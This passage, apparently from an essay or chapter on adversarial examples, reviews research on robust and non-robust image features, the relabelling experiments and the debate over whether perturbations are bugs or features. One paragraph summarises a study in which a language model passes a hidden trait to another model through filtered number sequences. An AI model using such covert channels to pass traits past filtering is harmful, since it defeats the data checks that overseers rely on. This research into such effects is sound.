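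However, the new network is much less robust than the one that filtered its training images. Part of the loss is ordinary failure to generalize. Under attack, a network trained on the robust dataset scored 77% on its own training images, 62% on new images that had gone through the same filter and 48% on normal test photographs. The filter may also let some non-robust features through. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the robust dataset and tested it with a larger attack budget of 8/255 per pixel value. This stronger attack removed nearly all the benefit, leaving a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They concluded from further measurements that the dataset still contains non-robust features.

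Most labels in the control set look wrong, yet a network trained on it still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. When the procedure started from random noise instead of photographs, the control network's accuracy was only 45.6%, possibly because images made from noise are too unlike real ones. The choice of starting images made little difference for the robust dataset, with accuracy of 84.1% from noise and 85.4% from photographs.

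### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

Filtering showed that removing some features makes a network less vulnerable. It didn't show directly that the patterns in adversarial perturbations predict anything. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on adversarial examples whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. For each training image, choose a target class $t$ other than the one people would give.
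3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, within a length of 0.5, so that the network from step 1 gives it the label $t$.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network, from random weights, on the stored images only.
6. Test the new network on the original test photographs with their correct labels.

A stored image might look like a normal cat but carry the label "deer". If perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should fail the test in step 6. Suppose the attack moved images along a direction like Tanay and Griffin's $u$, in which natural photographs don't vary. The new network would learn that a positive value along $u$ means "deer" and a negative value means something else. Ordinary photographs have a value of zero there, so the network would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10.

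The team chose the targets in two ways. In the *random* version, $t$ is any class, drawn with equal probability. (This sometimes picks the correct class by accident, contrary to step 2, but only one time in ten.) In the *deterministic* version, $t$ is always the next class in a fixed order, so that every cat gets the label "deer", every deer gets "dog", and so on. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". For Restricted ImageNet they raised the allowed length to 3, because the images are larger. The test accuracies on unmodified photographs were:

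| Labels of the training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, deterministic labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks in the last two rows trained on examples that would have taught a person nothing true about cats, yet they classified unaltered cats far better than chance. The ImageNet column is harder to judge because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet. If the test set keeps those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The relabelled images wouldn't teach a network to do that, since only a small share of them are labelled "dog", but the CIFAR-10 numbers are still cleaner evidence.

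The deterministic version is the harder test because, in the random version, a new network could succeed by learning robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. When the images are given random labels, half of those labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 and doesn't predict the label. The attack then pushes each image toward its label. The images labelled "cat" end up with values of $1.1$ and $-0.9$, which average $+0.1$, and those labelled "dog" average $-0.1$. A new network could learn from this small difference that a positive value means "cat", which is also true of ordinary photographs. People use this feature too, so the network's success would not be evidence about non-robust features.

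With deterministic labels this can't happen. Every cat is labeled "dog", and the attack can only lower the feature's value from $1$ to $0.9$. Every dog is labeled "cat", with a value of $-0.9$. The feature now predicts the training labels very well, but with the wrong sign, so a network that uses it will misclassify ordinary cats and dogs. Robust features therefore lower the new network's accuracy in the final test, so its 43.7% must come from the non-robust features that the attack reversed.

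Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the same network gave an ordinary photograph the next label in the sequence, such as "deer" for a cat. A network that had learned from the visible animals would almost always do this, but this one did it for 16.2% of the photographs. It gave the correct label for 43.7% and some other wrong label for the rest. The network seems to have relied more on the perturbations than on the animals.

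Perturbations made against a robust network don't have this effect. Small changes barely affect such a network's answer, so the perturbed images should contain little that goes with the new label. A network trained on the deterministic version of these images classified 5.8% of the test photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing, and gave 65.5% of them the next label in the order. It had learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels. With random labels, a network trained on images perturbed against the robust network reached 25.2% accuracy. This is above chance, which suggests that the loophole is real, since attacks on a robust network mostly change robust features.

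The deterministic version also rules out an uninteresting kind of feature that satisfies the formal definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a useless, fragile quantity to a useful, robust one gives a feature that is both useful and non-robust. If ordinary networks used only such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail the test. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't exclude these mixtures and that, in this respect, the experiment establishes more than the definitions can express.

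Other researchers have replicated the relabelling experiment. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each wrote his own code and replicated the deterministic result. Goh also replicated the random one. He estimated that the loophole adds a little to the accuracy with random labels and found no sign of it with deterministic ones. Crawford and colleagues got accuracy well above chance with both versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10.

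Random relabelling also works on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* on five collections, with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and a perturbation budget of 4/255. On microscope images of nine classes of tissue, the network trained only on relabelled images reached 59% accuracy averaged over the classes, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 82%, where guessing would give 50%. They didn't try the deterministic version, so some of this accuracy could be due to the loophole.

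### Transfer between architectures

In the simplified setting of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial perturbations transfer between classifiers because every accurate classifier relies on the same weak cues. If real networks also share non-robust features, this could explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the CIFAR-10 images with deterministic labels, which they had perturbed against a ResNet-50. The architectures were VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and another ResNet-50. They reasoned that an architecture that learns a lot from these images readily picks up the original ResNet-50's non-robust features, so adversarial examples made against that ResNet-50 should also fool normally trained networks of the same architecture more often.

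The architectures that did better on the test photographs were indeed fooled more often by the adversarial examples. Test accuracies ranged from 25% to 50%, and the adversarial examples' success rates from 60% to 100%. The same trend appeared when the team counted only cases in which the second network gave the exact class the attacker had aimed for. This is modest evidence, since it consists of five data points, all from convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) trained on one dataset.

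Nakkiran (2019), in the Distill comment *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fall at the opposite end of the trend. They didn't transfer between networks, and they taught a new network nothing useful. They also show that some adversarial examples don't depend on predictive features, which Ilyas and colleagues accept.

### Two ways of measuring a small change

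Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model in which it is possible to calculate exactly where the vulnerability comes from. The model has two classes, and the points of each class form a bell-shaped cloud:

$$y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*, \Sigma_*).$$

The positive class is centred at $\mu_*$ and the negative class at $-\mu_*$. The matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how widely the points in each class spread in each direction, and is the same for both classes. A learner estimates $\mu_*$ and $\Sigma_*$ from examples as $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, then classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates vary independently, this means multiplying each one by its estimated mean in the positive class, dividing by its estimated variance, and adding up the results.

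In a two-coordinate example, the first coordinate has class means of $\pm 1$ and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has class means of $\pm 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing the positive class's means by the variances gives the weights $1/1 = 1$ and $0.1/0.0025 = 40$. A typical positive point, $(1, 0.1)$, has the score $1 + 4 = 5$. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.2 only reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the second by 0.2 moves the point to $(1, -0.1)$, where the score is $1 - 4 = -3$ and the label flips.

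Both changes have the same length in the usual sense, which is the sense people use when they set a budget. But the data suggest a different measure. The second coordinate naturally varies by only 0.05 within a class, so a change of 0.2 is four standard deviations, whereas in the first coordinate it is a fifth of one. Statisticians call this second kind of length the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\|\delta\|_{\Sigma_*} = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \delta}.$$

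A non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is short by people's measure and long by the data's measure.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that the vulnerability depends on how far the two measures disagree. Suppose that attackers may choose any change but pay a price $C$ for its size, and let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be the variances of the data in the $d$ directions. The attack then raises the average loss by

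$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( \frac{C v_i}{C v_i - 1} \right)^2 - d.$$

The formula holds only if $C$ is greater than one divided by the smallest variance, because otherwise the attackers could raise the loss without limit. With $C = 2$ and two variances of 1, the increase is $4 + 4 - 2 = 6$. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, it is about $2.4 + 36 - 2 \approx 36$. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, and then the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

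Adversarial training in this model learns the true class centres but a distorted spread:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in every direction, and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The formula gives $\Sigma_*$ when the budget is zero, and with a larger budget the learner acts as if every direction had some extra spread. In the example with two coordinates, $1/\lambda = 0.1$ raises the first variance from 1 to 1.19 and the second from 0.0025 to about 0.117. The weights change from 1 and 40 to 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy on ordinary points falls from 98.7% to 86%, while accuracy under the worst change of length 0.2 rises from 9% to 79%.

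The direction in which the score rises fastest also changes, from 83 degrees away from the line between the two class centres for the ordinary classifier to 40 degrees for the robust one. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for the worst case, as a possible explanation of why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. They also describe a set of points that a classifier can separate perfectly and robustly, even though ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary. In such a case, adversarial training makes the classifier more robust without reducing its accuracy.

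Ilyas et al. interpret adversarial training as a way of imposing a prior, a preference for some features over others that comes from people and not from the data. They call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people choose the standard by which a change counts as small, and a classifier that learned only from the data need not follow that standard. This view also leads them to doubt that an explanation of an ordinary network's decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

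However, the model doesn't include human judgments of similarity. The mismatch it describes is between the data and the ordinary length of a change, which, like a limit on each pixel, is only a rough substitute for how different two images look to us.

### What the experiments support

The relabelling experiment, especially its deterministic version, supports the third of the six steps in the argument about natural properties, which is that the property behind the flip predicts the class in unaltered natural images. The transfer results give some support to the second step, that the flip doesn't come from a fault of one network. So does the fact that a new network can learn from perturbations made against an old one.

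The third step holds better for some new images than for others. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks trained on relabelled images on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 55% with random labels and 44% with deterministic ones, so the patterns aren't limited to one set of test photographs. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images with blur, noise, compression and similar damage. The networks trained on relabelled images did only slightly better than chance, except on the X-rays. On the damaged tissue images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76% to 46%. In Goodman's terms, non-robust features look projectible across images that people gathered and processed in the same way, but much less so across other images. This is consistent with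 Buckner's suggestion that some of these features may be artifacts of the processing.

Ilyas and colleagues didn't test the fourth step, that people don't use the property, on human subjects. They describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and they support this in two ways. First, the perturbation budget is small and the perturbed sample images look almost the same as the originals, so they conclude that people would still recognize the original class. This seems right, and it suggests that people don't rely on the altered patterns as heavily as the network does. Second, as their "thus" indicates, they treat being incomprehensible as a consequence of being brittle.

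That inference doesn't follow from the definitions. Whether a feature is robust depends on the budget, and with a large enough budget even ears are non-robust, because an attacker could paint them out. A feature that fails at a small budget may still be visible to people. For example, the input value with class means of $\pm 0.02$ differs between the classes by about ten steps on the 256-level scale. Nobody would notice that difference in a single pixel, but people may well be able to see it over a large even area, such as a patch of sky, and they could perhaps learn to use it if someone told them the labels. A feature could also survive every change within the budget and still be one that no person would think of using.

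## Features or faults: the dispute since 2019

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the class. It doesn't show that all of them do, or that a pattern one kind of network picks up would help any other learner. The patterns could be properties of the photographs, like the stripes on a zebra, by-products of how people build and train networks, or a mixture of the two. This argument began with the comments in Distill in August 2019, and researchers were still publishing on it in 2026.

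### Two ways to make a fragile feature

A feature can be useful and non-robust for two very different reasons. Goh demonstrated this with linear features, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. Let $a$ be the list of weights and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of the weighted sum over natural images. The feature is then $f(x) = a \cdot x / \sigma_a$. If an attacker may change the image by a length of up to $\varepsilon$,

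$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{\sigma_a}.$$

The first term is the usefulness on unaltered images. The second is the most an attack can reduce that usefulness, and it is large when the weights are large but the weighted sum varies little across natural images.

Goh measured how useful and how fragile different features were for the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. The features were the separate directions in which the images vary, from broad patterns to fine detail. Fine detail was more fragile but less useful, and no single direction was both clearly useful and clearly fragile. He therefore had to combine directions to build features that were both, and he found two ways to do it.

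An *ensemble* is a sum of many fragile directions, each given whichever sign agrees with the label more often. The sum predicts the label well even though each direction predicts it poorly, as with the 10,000 weak cues of Tsipras and colleagues. A network that learns an ensemble is using real evidence in the photographs.

A *containment* mixes a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. Suppose one input has a standard deviation of 1 and a usefulness of 0.9, and a second has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the label. With a budget of 0.1, the first input alone has a robust usefulness of 0.8. A mixture that gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 20 has a usefulness of 0.88 on natural images, nearly as high as the first input alone, because the second input barely varies. But an attack can reduce this by 1.96, to a robust usefulness of $-1.08$.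 A network that learned this mixture would have a useful feature with an unnecessary sensitivity added, but no evidence that people lack.

The deterministic relabelling experiment rules out containments as the whole explanation, but a network could still have both kinds of feature. Goh was surprised that the experiment could separate the two when the formal definition doesn't, and he called finding a short definition that does an open problem. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had designed their definitions to describe and predict the results of their own experiments.

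### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that are pure faults. An ordinary attack follows the gradient toward the wrong class, and that direction may include real evidence. For example, an attack that turns a dog into a plane might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To keep such evidence out, he trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random weights, and then looked for the image that minimizes

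$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ is the wrong label, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the other networks and $y$ is the correct label. The first term pushes the attacked network toward the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. A change that would count as evidence for "plane" in the other ten networks raises the second term, so the attack avoids it.

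He then tested the perturbations on a new ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. He also repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment with them, in which every cat gets the label "deer" and so on:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network into the same class | Network trained on relabelled images: correct class | Network trained on relabelled images: next class in the order |
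|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they were designed to attack, but they almost never fool a new one. A network trained on images with these perturbations learns nothing from the perturbations and gives the visible animals the wrong labels.

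In the original deterministic experiment, the new network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they would expect this if the perturbations contain strong evidence and not just a trace of it. When Nakkiran used the ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255, however, the visible objects had more influence, by 40.4% to 23.7%. So the perturbations do teach the right classes, but how much influence they have relative to the visible object depends on the set-up.

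Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile evidence. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near $-1$ or $+1$ and a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A rule that adds up the pixel values withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give opposite answers to nearly identical images, which made its output change very steeply. After one pass through the training images the network was still robust, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

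His other objection was that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty because every dataset has features that meet it. For every robust feature, there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on other inputs. As with green and grue, the data give no reason to prefer one over the other, so whatever makes a network learn the fragile one has to come from the network or its training.

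In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues described two "worlds". In the first, adversarial examples come from flaws in networks that have nothing to do with the task, so better training could remove them. In the second, attacks reverse features that are useful for classifying ordinary images. They argued only that the second world is part of the truth, and said they were not claiming that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that they come purely from the dataset. They welcomed Nakkiran's black and white images as an example of a bug, but noted that the same network isn't vulnerable on that dataset without label noise or overfitting.

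They also held that no standard ingredient of training, such as the ResNet architecture, can fully explain the vulnerability, because the same ingredients produce a fairly robust network when the training images are the filtered ones. Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of adversarial example exist, those that exploit predictive patterns and those that are bugs. After this exchange, the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a considerably stronger claim than the one defended in the reply. The remaining questions were how common each kind is and what the predictive patterns are.

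### Noses and whiskers

Patterns that belong to the photographs can still be of very different kinds. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguished three types of feature:

- *Robust features* respond to patterns that people recognize, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- *Entangled non-robust features* respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat. On their own, these parts can look meaningless.
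- *Detached non-robust features* respond to artifacts, regularities in the dataset that are independent of the patterns people recognize.

They wanted to know whether ordinary networks learn entangled features or only detached ones. They first trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, which should teach only non-robust features. They then filtered the test photographs through a robust network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with training images, so that only robust features should still predict the class. If non-robust features were all detached, the networks trained on relabelled images would do no better than chance on the filtered test set.

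The networks did better than guessing, but sometimes not by much. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a network trained with random labels reached 21–23% across four strengths of the filter, while one trained with deterministic labels reached only 11–14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the figures were 24–31% with random labels and 22–24% with deterministic ones. The deterministic figures are more reliable because robust features can't raise them, so any accuracy above guessing should come from entangled features.

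This depends on the filter having removed every non-robust pattern. The measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest it didn't, so the relabelled networks may have been responding partly to the patterns it missed. The nine-class result still seems too large to dismiss, but the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence.

Springer and colleagues also found evidence that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of test images correctly when the filter was another ordinary ResNet-50, and 79.9% when the filter was a very slightly robust network. Adversarial examples made against slightly robust networks also transferred better to other networks, especially when the attacker wanted one particular wrong class.

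If many non-robust features are entangled, it is less clear that people do not use them, which is the fourth step in the argument about natural properties. People use a dog's nose to recognize a dog, although a faint trace of nose texture doesn't make them see a dog in a picture of a truck. In that case the network and the person respond to the same thing but give different weight to a small part of it.

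### Patterns under other training objectives

All the experiments so far trained networks on labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, thought that this made the test too easy. They compared non-robust features to backdoors. An attacker can add the same small mark to some training pictures, label them all "cat", and so produce a network that answers "cat" whenever the mark appears. The mark helps to classify those pictures, but nobody would call it a property of cats. Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should stay useful when networks learn in other ways. They compared ordinary supervised training with three objectives that use no labels:

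- Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar internal vectors, and different photographs dissimilar ones.
- Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image.
- Diffusion trains a network to remove random noise from an image.

They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, with supervised networks as filters. They trained a network on each version with each objective, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal vectors. They divided the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs by the accuracy that the same objective gives with ordinary training images. They call the lowest of the four ratios the *cross-paradigm relative usefulness*.

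The ratio of accuracy with the robust version of CIFAR-10 to accuracy with ordinary images was 0.791, and for the non-robust version it was 0.307. An objective that reaches 80% with ordinary images would therefore reach about 25% with the non-robust ones. This is poor but above the 10% expected from guessing, so the non-robust patterns still had some value. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust images was 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 under diffusion.

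Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust images from a contrastive network, starting from noise. Another contrastive network trained on these images reached 60.0% accuracy. A supervised network reached 18.7%, and a masked-image network reached 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

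The difference between attack objectives depends partly on their details. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.5% without an attack and 70.3% under an attack that used the full contrastive objective. A simplified version of that objective, which only pushed the internal vector away from its original position, reduced accuracy to 33.2%. An attack on the classification objective reduced it to 0.8%.

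I doubt that the backdoor comparison works.

An attacker has to plant the mark, whereas non-robust patterns predict the class in unaltered photographs. The results under other objectives are harder to dismiss, but they have a less dramatic explanation. An objective without labels rewards a network for telling pictures apart or reconstructing them. Non-robust patterns are faint by construction, so a network trained this way can discard them even if they predict the class well. The experiments therefore measure whether an objective rewards keeping the pattern. In Quine's terms, the training objective and the architecture each supply part of the spacing of qualities.

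Li and colleagues' second criticism concerns the robust dataset. They attacked networks with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is stronger than projected gradient descent, at a budget of 4/255. Networks trained on a robust dataset with ordinary supervised learning reached a robust accuracy of at most about 12%. In a comparison of training objectives, contrastive training gave 0.2% and masked image modelling 2.7%. They inferred that the data can't be the only source of the vulnerability, since networks stay vulnerable even when the data contain only robust features.

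### Counting the bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples use predictive patterns and how many do not. They call an adversarial example a *bug* if it doesn't add or remove any feature of the data. Nobody can list those features, so they used other networks as a stand-in:

1. Train the network to be attacked, and four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights.
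2. Attack the first network, and keep the altered images that succeed.
3. Run the original and the altered image through the other four networks, and average their output probabilities.
4. Measure how far the average output moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
5. Divide by the typical distance between the outputs for two natural images that have the two labels in question.

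A result of 1 means that the altered cat differs from the original as much as a real deer does, according to the other four networks. A result near 0 means that the change affects only the attacked network. For example, if the output moves by 0.04 and natural cats and deer are typically 0.8 apart, the result is 0.05. Crawford and colleagues reported how many successful adversarial examples fall below 0.05, among other cut-offs. For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50, the shares were:

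| Training method | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 9.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 29.8% | 26.1% | 18.1% | 2.3% |

At the smallest budget, about half of the successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs by this cut-off. At 8/255, the usual budget in this literature, almost none were. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, since any change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. But the attack keeps moving toward the wrong class for 100 steps, and with a larger budget it also changes patterns that the other networks respond to. An attacker who wants a bug at 8/255 can still find one nearly every time with Nakkiran's method.

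Further results suggest that the measure picks out a real difference. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial examples. Examples from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, but those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. So a bug depends on the exact position and colour of the pixels, while a pattern that other networks share mostly survives such changes.

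The other result is that sharpness-aware training, which searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, removed most of the bugs but hardly changed how easy it was to manipulate the shared patterns. Manipulating them took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value, or about 3/255, with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051, or about 13/255, with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore protects against both kinds of attack, while sharpness-aware training protects only against attacks that use bugs. This fits the two worlds of Engstrom and colleagues rather well.

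Crawford and colleagues also answered the second criticism by Li and colleagues. If networks trained on the robust dataset were vulnerable because of bugs, most successful attacks on them should score near 0. At 8/255, only 6.4% scored below 0.05. They then used one of these networks as a filter to make new images, which looked like those from an ordinary network, not a robust one. They concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, because the robust dataset still contains them. They added that features depend on how a network processes the input as well as on the dataset.

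However, a weakness that every ResNet-50 develops would count as a feature of the data under this measure, because all five networks share an architecture and a training procedure. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a spectrum, and they note that their method assumes networks with different starting weights learn nearly the same thing.

### Crowded internal vectors

A shared weakness of that kind is plausible. Some researchers now explain adversarial examples by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its internal vector has entries. If a vector has 512 entries, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to each other. A network that represents 5,000 features has to use directions that overlap, so turning on one feature also slightly turns on others. This usually does little harm, because few features are active in any one image.

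An attacker can exploit the overlap between features. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. If a natural image fully activates two of the others, the feature's reading changes by 0.2, which the network can learn to ignore. But if an attacker raises all 100 by 0.1, the reading rises by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as if the feature itself were fully present. Without the overlap, an attacker who could raise each feature by at most 0.1 could raise the reading by only 0.1. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' adding-up argument, applied to features instead of pixels.

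Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether vulnerability to adversarial examples is linked to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each feature is rarely active. Networks that represented more features were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features share directions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks represented. These results are evidence that superposition affects robustness and that robustness affects superposition, but only in toy networks.

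Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it directly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to rebuild an internal vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoder rebuilt the vectors of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last block of layers from about 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they accept that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

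Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation should succeed. In their artificial task, each class has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into fewer numbers than there are classes, so the class directions $w_i$ must overlap. To move an example from class $s$ to class $t$, the best attack changes the inputs of each class $i$ in proportion to

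$$w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

If the directions are all at right angles, this is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$, and the attacker can succeed only by actually making the inputs of class $t$ the largest. With no compression, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With compression, projected gradient descent found perturbations nearly parallel to the predicted ones (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

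Their results on transfer matter most for the dispute. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks with different starting weights arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data made neighbouring classes active together, all the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. So adversarial examples can transfer because of a fault in the networks, an awkward arrangement of class directions that the data lead different networks to share.

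The evidence from real image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the last layer of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They compared the predicted and actual effects of attacks on the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer output two numbers, but that network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten numbers, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, because it made the network use fewer dimensions. They claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), their attack formula doesn't by itself establish superposition as the source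 of the vulnerability, and the tests on deep networks show only correlations.

A superposition account must also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they do not test this explanation. Stevinson and colleagues' formula gives it some support, because the change it prescribes includes increasing the target class's own inputs, which is real evidence for that class. On that reading, superposition explains why a small amount of evidence has such a large effect, but the evidence itself still comes from the data.

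### What passes between networks

In a 2019 Distill comment, Eric Wallace suggested another reading of the relabelling experiment, in which the labels pass on what the first network had learned. He also showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect works across architectures, so the first network can't be passing on its weights, only features, as they had claimed. For example, suppose a mediocre network labels every green picture "frog". A new network trained on those labels will learn to connect green with frogs, and because many frog photographs are green, it will do better than guessing on ordinary photographs.

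Language models offer a parallel case where the starting weights do matter. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the trait, but only when both models came from the same base model, so the signal is specific to one family of networks. They also proved that when two networks share their starting weights, a small step of training the second on the first's outputs moves it toward the first, whatever the inputs are.

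The patterns in ordinary adversarial examples are different, because a network with random starting weights and a different architecture can learn from them and then classify unaltered photographs. It could not learn to do this from patterns that were only one network's quirks or a weakness shared by many networks. So at the usual perturbation sizes, most of these patterns are properties of the photographs that predict the labels. But the label-free experiments indicate that they may be of little use to a learner with a different objective, and the work on superposition indicates that their strong effect on a network is partly due to how it stores its features. Bugs are easy to find if an attacker looks for them, but each is specific to one network, so they are poor evidence about what neural networks in general treat as similar.

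## Whether people respond to the same perturbations

The fourth step of the argument about natural properties is that people do not use the property that flips the network's label. Ilyas and colleagues only inferred this, but other researchers have tested it directly on people, starting in 2018.

An experiment of this kind could find three kinds of response. People might merely detect a perturbation, for example by noticing that one of two photographs looks slightly grainy. The perturbation might sway a forced choice, so that people who must answer "cat" or "dog" pick the attacker's label slightly more often than they otherwise would. Or it might change what people see, so that the dog looks like a cat and they would say "cat" unprompted. Only this last response would put people in the network's position. But a swayed choice would still count against a strict reading of step four, provided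 nothing else about the image, such as its sharpness, explains it.

### Brief glimpses of strongly altered images

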